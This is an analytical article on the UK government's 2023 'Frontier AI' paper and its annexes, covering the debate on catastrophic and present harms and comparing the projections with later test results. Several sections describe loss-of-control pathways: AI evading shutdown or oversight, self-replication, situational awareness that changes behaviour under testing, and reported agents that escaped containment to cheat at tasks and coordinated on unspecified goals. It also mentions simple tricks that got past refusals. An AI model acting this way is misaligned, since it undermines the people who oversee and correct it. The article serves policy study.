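# The UK's 2023 paper "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" and what followed it

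## What the government published in October 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) is a discussion paper on what the most advanced AI models could do at the time, how they might improve and what dangers they might pose. The government published it with two annexes on 25 October 2023, a week before hosting the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented all three papers in a speech on 26 October. A third annex followed in April 2025.

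AI had come to public attention over the previous year. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). In March 2023 a large group of researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in the press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) that Britain was now the first country to formally summarise the risks of AI.

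### The papers and their status

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) produced the discussion paper. The original PDF is titled *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) and subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". DSIT set out to show that the risks deserved more study, and it proposed no new rules. It was not hostile to the technology, and the danger it ranked highest was a loss of trust in AI, which would "permanently deny us and future generations" the benefits.

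Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is a short assessment of generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, sound or video. It looks about 18 months ahead and leaves out military risks. It draws on intelligence assessments as well as research and expert opinion. Sunak (2023) used stronger terms in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, where he spoke of "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities" and called the decision to publish the government's analysis "highly unusual".

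The judgements in Annex B use a probability yardstick, a scale that matches phrases to ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50% and "almost certain" 95 to 100%. The writers judged criminals "highly likely" to take up generative AI as fast as the general population, which means a probability of 80 to 90%.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials on scientific evidence, produced Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI*. It looks ahead to 2030 and summarises five scenarios, which are set out in full in *AI 2030 Scenarios*, now Annex C. In October 2023 GO-Science expected to publish the full report "shortly". The report is dated January 2024 but was not published until 28 April 2025. On 15 June 2026 GO-Science published a revised set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, to replace it. In the new edition, GO-Science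 reported that departments across government had used the 2023 set to stress-test their policies. The web pages of the older papers are also dated April 2025, but the definition of frontier AI and the disclaimers have the same wording there as in the October 2023 PDFs.

The government published the paper and its annexes as material for discussion. DSIT wrote that its paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government), and GO-Science wrote "Not a statement of government policy" at the top of Annex A. Annex B has no such disclaimer, but it is an annex to DSIT's paper, which has one. The scenarios in Annex C are "policy off", meaning GO-Science assumed no new action by the UK government.

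Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper. They were Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning; Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of inflated claims about AI; William Isaac of Google DeepMind; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models; Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute; and John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York. DSIT noted that the panel "only provided comments for consideration", so their involvement does not imply endorsement. Narayanan and Christiano, in particular, would be unlikely to endorse the same text on this subject.

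### What counts as frontier AI

DSIT defined frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 these were mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard.

Because the definition refers to "today's" models and sets no test score or amount of computing power, the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model. GPT-4 met it in October 2023 because no better model was then on the market, but a new model with exactly the same abilities would fall far short of it in December 2026. GO-Science noted in Annex C that what counts as frontier will change over time, and its scenarios concern the most capable models available in 2030. The UK government said in its introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that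 it was still working to identify where the frontier lay and where it might move.

Most laws use a different test. According to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the American think tank Third Way, the most common legal test is the amount of computation used in training, and the threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵ operations. A fixed number lets a company know in advance whether the rules apply to it, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of each operation. DSIT's wording avoids that problem, but applying it requires deciding which models are the best. Legislators can also combine the two approaches. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, points out that the EU's Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models. Scholarly papers have also adopted the British definition, including *Governing AI Beyond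 the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

GO-Science did not use the term quite consistently. In Annex A, it listed the improvements that future systems would need to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", including better memory and planning, more autonomy and some ability to improve themselves after release. But the best models of 2023 already met the definition, which included models that matched the most advanced ones of the time. GO-Science seems to have had a stricter idea of generality in mind in Annex A. It added that most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, would require the same improvements.

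Narrow systems fall outside the definition however powerful they are. DSIT's examples were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the image generator DALL·E 3, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The boundary is less clear in biology, because a general model can operate a specialised tool for someone who could not use it alone, so DSIT returned to AlphaFold2, a later version, in its pages on biological weapons. The summit's organisers used a different scope, which included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excluded low-risk narrow systems and general models behind the frontier.

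### From language model to agent

DSIT explained that developers make a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, they run millions or billions of documents through the model, which repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its first guesses are random. The training procedure compares each guess with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more probable. By the end, the model predicts the next token in an unfamiliar document better than people can. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data to suit it to particular tasks or bring its behaviour closer to what they want. Pre-training uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its abilities. Developing the most capable models of 2023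 cost tens of millions of pounds.

A model on its own can only produce output in response to a request. Programmers turn it into an agent, which takes many steps towards a goal with little human involvement, by adding software that DSIT called a scaffold. The scaffold prompts the model to plan the steps and carry them out one at a time, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. The model itself does not change. AutoGPT, the best-known agent of 2023, ran on GPT-4 in this way and often got stuck in loops.

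DSIT concluded that people other than the developer can make a model more capable once they have access to it, because better scaffolds, tools and prompts cost very little compared with pre-training. A test before release may therefore understate what the model will later do.

### Conditions that make every risk worse

Before discussing specific dangers, DSIT described six conditions that could make any of them worse. This part of the paper relies least on forecasts because most of it describes the state of the industry in 2023.

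The problems begin at the design stage, because nobody can foresee everything that people will ask of a system that answers in free text. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users had found that simple tricks, such as telling the model to respond affirmatively, often got past the refusals. Developers also cannot specify in code exactly how they want a model to behave. They teach it indirectly, for instance from data about which answers people prefer, and the model may learn something other than what they intended.

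DSIT called the safety testing of the time "ad-hoc" and found no established standards or scientific grounding for it. Researchers studying models' internal mechanisms had explained only a small fraction of behaviours, in toy models far smaller than commercial ones. Others tested behaviour from outside, but they could try only some of the possible inputs and had no reliable way to extrapolate to the rest.

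Once a model is in use, it may be hard to find out who is using it and for what. A company that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access can watch for abuse and withdraw the service. If it lets anyone download the model, it cannot take it back, and users can cheaply remove the safety features. DSIT nevertheless considered open release essential for innovation and for wider research into safety. Restricting access also does not always stop others from imitating a model without its safeguards. Researchers had used responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, an openly released model that lacked the same safeguards.

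Standards bodies were still working on AI, governments had little capacity to check models independently, and developers had only weak reasons to fill the gap themselves. DSIT compared the problem to carbon emissions. A company that releases an unsafe model bears only part of the harm, so it has too little incentive to prevent it, and it may fall behind its rivals if it spends more on safety than they do. DSIT also worried that the market could have too few competitors. Training costs keep small firms out, and a leader may pull further ahead by collecting data from its users or by using its own AI to speed up its research. DSIT did not discuss whether fixing one of these problems would make the other worse. For example, more competition might increase the pressure to spend less on safety.

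### Three headings for the risks

DSIT then sorted the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms it covered were the spread of false or unreliable information, the disruption of jobs, and bias. Bias can arise without anyone intending it, because a model learns from text that reflects old inequalities and may repeat them when an employer uses it to help choose whom to hire. Deleting race and gender from the data has generally failed to fix this, since a model can infer both from names and places.

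Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, and DSIT's main examples were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. AI systems had already helped create computer viruses that change over time to escape detection, which used to take experts much longer. DSIT thought the models of 2023 were of limited help to attackers because they so often gave wrong or useless answers, but it expected that help to grow.

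The third heading, loss of control, covers situations in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that have real influence. DSIT called the catastrophic version "hypothetical and hotly disputed". The summit's organisers still chose misuse and loss of control as their two main subjects. They thought existing international bodies and national programmes were better placed to deal with societal harms.

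### How GO-Science built its scenarios

GO-Science prepared Annex A between April and September 2023, through desk research and consultation with more than 50 experts. The published list of contributors includes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, social scientists, philosophers, and officials from across Whitehall and from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It also includes seven people from Google DeepMind. GO-Science was alert to conflicts of interest and warned in Annex A that many of those who claim AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in the models that are supposed to lead to it.

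The full account of the method is in Annex C, for which GO-Science counted over 70 experts across the two reports. Its staff began with 27 separate uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five:

- the capability of AI systems
- who owns them, who has access to them and what limits their supply
- their safety
- how much people and businesses use them, and for what
- the geopolitical context

For each of the five uncertainties, GO-Science described two extreme outcomes for 2030. On capability, the low extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight, and the high extreme was an early AGI that sets its own goals. GO-Science admitted that such pairs were "unrealistically binary", but they kept the number of possible combinations to a manageable 32 (2⁵).

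Next the team compared the outcomes in pairs to find any that were incompatible. Each incompatible pair ruled out all eight of the worlds that contained it, and thirteen worlds remained. Experts then voted, and GO-Science chose five that it considered sufficiently diverse and interesting. It then wrote the narratives and restored the detail that the two-way choices had removed.

GO-Science did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The experts looked for plausibility and variety, so the five are not equally likely, and the most likely future may not be among them. GO-Science also deliberately weighted the set towards futures with problems by excluding largely benign ones, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need policy intervention and the scenarios were meant to test such policies. When GO-Science scored the scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, none got more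 than 3 for global cooperation.

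## The dispute over catastrophic risk

In the discussion paper, the UK government described two ways people could lose control of AI. People could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could not take those decisions back, or the systems could act to increase their own influence. The two can combine, because a system that already runs something important is better placed to gain more influence.

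### Handing over decisions

The gradual route begins when organisations use systems that cause unintended harm. It requires neither superhuman machines nor bad intentions. DSIT's examples were recommendation algorithms that lead people to consume more extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients in the United States. Organisations keep such systems, and give them more to do, because they are often as effective as people or cheaper. As AI improves, competition adds to the pressure to use it. Users also trust it too much. In a Deloitte survey that DSIT cited, 43% of people who used generative AI believed that its output was always factually correct.

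Once much of the economy depends on AI systems, putting people back in charge becomes expensive. It may also be risky if the systems have changed their surroundings in ways nobody understands. Society could then drift in a direction no developer intended. DSIT compared this to climate change, which is difficult to stop even though many people can see it happening.

DSIT called the harmful systems already in use "misaligned", which is too broad a use of the word. A medical algorithm that recommends the wrong prescription works poorly, but it need not be pursuing some other goal. The argument about dependence still holds, because dependence on a poor tool is also hard to reverse, but it becomes an argument about automation in general.

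### Systems that act to gain influence

For the other route, according to DSIT, a system must be disposed to take actions that reduce human control and be able to succeed when people try to stop it.

The disposition could come from a person. A terrorist might want to cause as much harm as possible, and some people believe that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor. Such a person could give a system the objective of preserving itself. But the disposition could also arise without anyone asking for it, by the following steps:

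- Developers do not know how to ensure that a system pursues only the goals they intend.
- Researchers have seen many systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory.
- Many possible goals are easier to achieve with less human control, since a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing.
- Future systems may consistently take whatever actions advance their goals.

The laboratory results supported the second step, but the conclusion depends on the last step, which was a conjecture about systems that did not yet exist.

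DSIT expected the most immediately dangerous capabilities to be manipulating people and exploiting flaws in software, because the models of 2023 had almost no means of acting in the physical world. It listed early signs of manipulation. A companion chatbot based on GPT-3 quickly won its users' trust, and one user described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships". Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to echo a user's opinions, and they lied more persuasively in simple deception games. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one opinion, and they agreed with that opinion considerably more often in a later survey. A system skilled at hacking could gain money, computing power and access to infrastructure. No model could yet survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet, although agents had managed some of the tasks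 involved.

The studies of manipulation are evidence that models can influence people, but DSIT did not claim they showed that any model was trying to gain power, and they do not show this. It judged that the abilities of AI systems in 2023 were too weak to pose a significant risk. It also said that for a catastrophe to happen, AI systems would need control over something with large effects, such as military or financial systems.

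### Existential risk in Annex A

In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, GO-Science went further than DSIT and considered existential risk, which it defined as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose such a threat. This finding is weak because it gives no probability and would be true of many poorly understood dangers. GO-Science added that many experts thought such an outcome very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it.

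The summary changed "very low" to "highly unlikely". That was an unfortunate choice, because Annex A also reproduces the government's probability yardstick, on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%. Experts who dismiss the danger presumably do not think the chance of extinction or collapse is at least one in ten. "Remote chance", which covers 0 to 5%, would have been closer. GO-Science was reporting other people's opinions and may not have meant the scale to apply, but readers who used it would think the risk was much higher than those experts meant.

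GO-Science described three pathways to catastrophe. In misalignment, a self-improving agent pursues its goal in a way that harms people and avoids correction or shutdown. Another pathway, overreliance, is much the same as DSIT's gradual route to loss of control. The remaining one, a single point of failure, has no close equivalent in DSIT's account. In it, intense competition leaves one company so far ahead that its model controls several key systems, or underlies the other models that do. Those systems then fail in unexpected ways, and the harm comes from that failure rather than from an AI resisting human control.

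The experts whom GO-Science consulted picked out five capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely:

- agency and autonomy
- the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, including by copying itself elsewhere
- the ability to cooperate with other highly capable AI systems
- situational awareness, for instance if it leads a model to behave differently in training than in use
- self-improvement

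The experts disagreed about whether these capabilities would appear only if someone designed them or could emerge unplanned. The answer matters for policy because a ban is better suited to things people choose to build. There were no agreed tests for any of the five capabilities. GO-Science listed possible safeguards, such as tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down. The experts disagreed about whether these would work, partly because nobody knew whether a model would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown.

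### What Sunak changed

Sunak said on 26 October that the reports "provide a stark warning". He discussed weapons, terrorism and crime, and then "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence.

Sunak put the danger more sharply than the papers did. He left out the gradual route and described only the most dramatic version. He also quoted a statement that DSIT had put in a footnote, signed by hundreds of experts in 2023, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. And he treated AI developers' warnings as a reason for leaders to act, although GO-Science had cautioned that commercial interests influence what such companies say.

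Sunak was more reassuring than DSIT about the likelihood, though. DSIT had reported that many experts thought the likelihood very low and that many others considered loss of control a real possibility, without taking a side. Sunak himself called the danger "most unlikely" and told people they need not be "losing sleep" over it for now. He mentioned experts who think it will never happen, but not those who think it will happen by default. This account suited his policy, since it presented the danger as serious enough to justify a new institute and a summit but unlikely enough to support his refusal to rush to regulate.

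### The case for acting under uncertainty

Sunak argued that however unlikely the risks were, "the consequences would be incredibly serious". Bengio, who had reviewed the discussion paper, made a similar case in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), where he accepted that the future was uncertain but said that "the severity of these risks is extraordinary". Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. A permanent loss of control would also leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

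The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and when the stakes are this high, almost any invented figure gives a frightening result. The severity of the risk also doesn't determine on its own what to do. Sunak used it to justify research and testing, while Bengio used it to justify licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and a requirement that developers show a system is safe before they train it.

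Some people thought the danger was much greater than the papers suggested. DSIT acknowledged their view in half a sentence, saying that they saw loss of control as "the default consequence of the current trajectory of AI development". It cited an article about the computer scientist Stuart Russell with a headline that described AI as a "civilization-ending" technology. DSIT's own argument gives this view some support. It said that companies were explicitly trying to build agents more capable than people, that nobody knew how to keep such systems from pursuing unintended goals, and that many of those goals would favour reducing human control. Someone who accepts all of that could reasonably ask why DSIT concluded only that more research was needed. DSIT would have to answer that each step was uncertain.

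### The case for present harms

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Amnesty International and Mozilla, sent Sunak an open letter about the summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quoted it at length. The signatories complained that the summit was taking place behind closed doors and gave too much attention to "remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, in ways such as "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped coordinate the letter, added that British public bodies were using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias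 "on a massive scale".

This criticism fits the summit better than the papers. DSIT gave societal harms their own heading and discussed bias in hiring, lending and healthcare, but the summit's organisers left those subjects to other bodies. The complaint about who attended the summit holds whether or not the existential risks are real.

The signatories put "frontier" in quotation marks because they objected to the term, which described systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The linguist Emily Bender, whose work with Alex Hanna both government papers cited for the sceptical side, has made a fuller argument against the broader term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that it has been a marketing term since its first use in a 1950s grant proposal, and that it makes unrelated tools for folding proteins, playing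 chess and producing text look like one technology. DSIT's definition of frontier AI avoids most of that problem because it excludes specialised systems such as AlphaFold. But it measures the frontier by the most advanced models, which come from a handful of companies, so those companies' products determine what the government studies.

Bender's 2026 position is also more hostile to the industry than the letter was. The signatories wanted to be included in the discussion and hoped to make AI "truly safe". *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) called it untenable to recognise the harms while leaving room for responsible use, and described governments as increasingly "in the thrall" of AI companies.

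### Who gains from the warnings

GO-Science gave the commercial objection some official support. It noted that many people who predict imminent AGI have a financial interest in it. It explained that a company attracts both investment and users if people believe its models are powerful and about to become more so, and that the users' data help to improve the models. GO-Science judged these incentives "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Independent experts could not easily check the claims because they generally had no access to the models' inner workings. Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, likewise warned that lawmakers could misjudge the debate if they did not recognise that some participants were motivated by potential revenue and others by national security.

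Sunak seems to have assumed that a company would not call its own product dangerous unless it had to. GO-Science's account suggests a motive for doing so, since a product that could threaten humanity must also be very powerful. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and many of those who gave warnings had no product to sell. Independent evidence also answers the suspicion better than a long list of signatures does. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected "a marketing stunt", but said that many independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour of AI agents in 2026.

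### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon one could happen and whether focusing on it draws attention away from present harms.

There are no past cases from which to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Estimates depend on whether training makes AI systems tend to resist control and whether countermeasures would fail. According to DSIT, some researchers doubt that anyone can assess such hypothetical scenarios. Their doubt, if correct, counts against both confident dismissals of the risk and confident predictions of catastrophe.

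People disagreed just as widely about timing. The experts GO-Science consulted expected an initial AGI anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. Several at the leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. If AGI is many decades away, governments can deal with today's harms and learn from them, but if it is only a few years away, they have to prepare before the evidence is complete. The commercial objection matters most here, because some of the shortest forecasts came from people whose employers benefited from them.

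GO-Science had addressed the critics' concern about attention before they wrote their letter. It said in Annex A that work on today's risks is "likely to be good preparation for some future Frontier risks", and that it would be inefficient to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. The signatories made nearly the same point, writing that tackling current problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

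GO-Science was right to qualify this claim with "some", because how far it holds depends on the risk. Independent audits, incident reports and better ways of explaining a model's decisions would help with both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous agent. DSIT described discrimination as a kind of alignment problem, because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. But a test for bias assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in the test, which might not be true of a model with situational awareness. Work on present harms also does little to prepare for a system that evades shutdown.

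Bengio makes the claim in the other direction. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that research by LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, would reduce the likelihood of algorithmic bias and misuse as well as loss of control. He also told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one. A little evidence from 2023 suggests that concern about one can increase discussion of the other. The AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, brought in people and subjects that the summit had left out, and Connected by Data, one of the letter's organisers, helped edit the report on the Fringe. But the signatories were asking for seats at Bletchley Park and civil servants' time, which, unlike public discussion, could not be expanded, at least in the short term.

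### Bengio and Narayanan in 2026

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026), one of the paper's reviewers, asks researchers at the leading laboratories to consider resigning. He admits that he once treated catastrophic risks as a remote problem that others would solve, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" and that development must slow down. He rejects the companies' argument that they must race because a rival or China would otherwise win, and he does not expect enough regulation in time. On the technical problem, however, he says he has never been more confident of a path to AI that remains under human control.

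Bengio's urgency comes partly from incidents that bear on disposition, the first of DSIT's requirements. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he described agents that escaped containment to cheat at their tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had specified. In 2023 DSIT could cite only laboratory examples.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against treating AI as something like a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will hold back AI's effects more than any limit on the technology. They also study whether AI could automate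 AI research, and report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers agents produced in their first tests.

Kapoor and his co-authors complain that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and so concentrate on slowing progress. They do not name Bengio, but the description fits him fairly well. They accept that slowing progress can provide valuable time, but they prefer to use many defences at once. Alignment would be only one of these, and much more effort would go into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

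According to DSIT, a catastrophic system would need control over something important. When organisations adopt AI slowly, people hand over that control later, which makes the risk from a gradual handover less urgent. Slow adoption is less of an obstacle to an agent that takes control by breaking into a system. Against that danger, Narayanan's approach relies heavily on resilience, which he and his co-authors call the most neglected defence today.

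## How the projections compare with what AI can do now

Several of the dates in the government's papers had passed by December 2026. Most of the evidence for checking the projections comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on its research on more than 30 systems. GO-Science's June 2026 scenarios added newer figures, including some from the AI company Anthropic and some from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. GO-Science prepared the scenarios with AISI, so the scenarios and AISI's report are not independent sources. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, covers mathematics, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian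 Raschka, covers open models.

Four of the eight statements in the table describe AI in October 2023. Later progress cannot make those wrong, but it shows how quickly they went out of date. The other four are about the future, and only two of them include a probability.

| Statement in October 2023 | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents "often get stuck in loops" | Success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025 (AISI) | True then, soon out of date |
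| GPT-4 scored in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition | An AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 (Aaronson) | True then, long out of date |
| Generative AI "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025 | AI did 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign reported in 2025 (GO-Science) | Depends on "fully" |
| Open models "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 | The best open model was still about three months behind in December 2026 (Raschka) | Right |
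| Demand for high-quality language data may outstrip supply by 2026 | Public text may run out before 2030 (GO-Science) | Probably too early |
| Unclear whether AI helps with biological weapons more than a web search does | Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol (AISI) | Partly answered: it helps with planning |
| No AI system can persist, copy itself and adapt on the internet | Success on simplified tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 (AISI) | Probably still true in 2025 |
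| Experts expect AGI anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never | GO-Science still placed it in the future in June 2026 | Cannot be scored |

Eight statements are a small sample, and a different eight could make the government's predictions look better or worse. In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, for example, officials judged that larger and better language models would "almost certainly" appear, which was easy to predict. They were equally confident that threats nobody had anticipated would emerge, and it is hard to imagine what would have proved that wrong.

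### Agents and mathematics

The agents of 2023 failed mainly because they could not notice and correct their own mistakes over a long series of steps. METR tracks this weakness by finding the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to GO-Science, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

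GO-Science also wrote that the length doubles about every seven months, which does not fit those figures. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months takes about seven and a half doublings, or one about every three months. At one doubling every seven months, the agents of February 2026 would have managed tasks of only about 40 minutes. Progress probably sped up. GO-Science took the seven-month figure from research published in 2025, which could not include the newest models. AISI's own results also suggest this. In 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 it reported a doubling "every few months" and said that the rate had increased.

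An agent with a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks still fails half of them. GO-Science cautioned that the measure covers software engineering, where a computer can check the answer, and not the messier work that fills most jobs. Even so, "stuck in loops" was no longer a fair description of the best agents by 2025.

DSIT's point that better scaffolds can improve performance cheaply has held up well. When AISI tested this on a public set of software problems, the best scaffolds built by outside developers in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the same generation of models using a minimal scaffold. The gap later narrowed, and AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less or the test had become too easy. In its cyber tests, an improved scaffold matched the results of an ordinary one with only about 13% of the computing budget. AISI found in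 2026 that allowing agents more computing power during a test also changes how capable they appear, which supports DSIT's warning that tests can understate a model's abilities.

The change in mathematics was larger. In Annex A, the UK government reported that GPT-4 ranked in the top 11% on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20% on the harder AMC 10. Experts disagreed about whether models achieved such scores by reasoning or by matching patterns in their training data, which might have contained the test questions. GO-Science expected future models to "solve more complex mathematics" but did not indicate how much more complex.

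On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely any efficient algorithm can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. OpenAI also released a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The model could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before. Aaronson's post also quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. This is very hard to explain as the recall of old examples, though it does not settle what goes on inside the model.

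### Hacking and the word "fully"

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the cyber tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level. Two years later the best models completed half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could do any of the tasks that usually need more than ten years' experience. Long attacks remained difficult. AISI built a simulated target network, and the models it tested there often completed the first stage of an attack but rarely the next two.

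According to GO-Science, Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI had automated 80 to 90% of a Chinese espionage campaign. Whether this counts against Annex B depends on how one reads its judgement that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".

On the probability yardstick, "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, which has a midpoint of 0.30. A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

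- If AI fully automated hacking: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- If it did not: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 in both cases. The government therefore did much better or much worse than that, depending on what "fully" means. Read literally, it means that no person takes part, but people did 10 to 20% of the work in this campaign. The deadline also matters, because Annex B's 18 months ran out in about April 2025 and Anthropic did not publish its report until November.

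The literal reading is fairer, and on that reading the judgement was sound. But it was of little use to people defending networks, because an attacker who needs a tenth of the usual staff can attack many more targets, and Annex B gave no probability for that. Even on the literal reading, the judgement soon became harder to maintain. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

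One result is also very weak evidence of whether 30% was the right number. A forecaster whose 30% judgements are perfectly calibrated will score 0.49 three times in ten and 0.09 the other seven, for an average of 0.21. Telling good judgement from luck takes dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes, and Annex B contains only a handful. In one of the clearer ones, the UK government also thought it "unlikely that the pace of technological development will slow" before 2025, and the pace did not slow.

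### Open models and the supply of text

The government gave open models a 10 to 20% chance of overtaking the leading commercial ones by 2025. They still had not done so by December 2026, when Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In June, GO-Science had also put the lag at about three months. The gap is wider on cyber tasks. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

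The forecast was right, but any comfort readers took from it was misplaced. Most of the experts behind Annex A thought that open developers, with the main exception of Meta, the American owner of Facebook, lacked the money and computing power to keep up. But Chinese companies, starting with DeepSeek in January 2025, became the leaders in open models. A lag of a few months also gives defenders little time, because an open model may well gain a dangerous ability within a year of a closed model.

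GO-Science based its warning about data on a 2022 estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. In its revision, it reported that public text written by people may run out before 2030. The estimates differ in scope, since not all public text is of high quality, but the predicted shortage has not stopped progress, partly because developers changed their methods. Until mid-2024, most gains came from pre-training on more text with more computing power. Since then, the largest gains have come from further training after that stage, including teaching models to work through a problem before they answer, which uses less text written by people. The data estimate was a poorer guide than DSIT's 2023 argument that a limit on any single input was unlikely to stop progress because the others could make up for it.

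### Biology, replication and incidents

In 2023 nobody knew whether a would-be attacker could learn anything from a chatbot that a search engine would not provide, because studies had not compared the two. AISI later compared them by asking people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for work with viruses. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

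Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for instance, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that slightly more than half of the AI group did. That is still a large effect, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1. But a workable plan is not enough to make a weapon, and Annex B had described materials, equipment and practical skill as further barriers. AISI has some evidence that AI also lowers the skill barrier, since novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who consulted the model more did better, though this may be because they were more diligent.

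GO-Science went further and wrote that AI systems had been found to "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse", citing Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to put stronger safeguards on a new model. Anthropic made a weaker claim, calling the step a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model gave serious help with such weapons.

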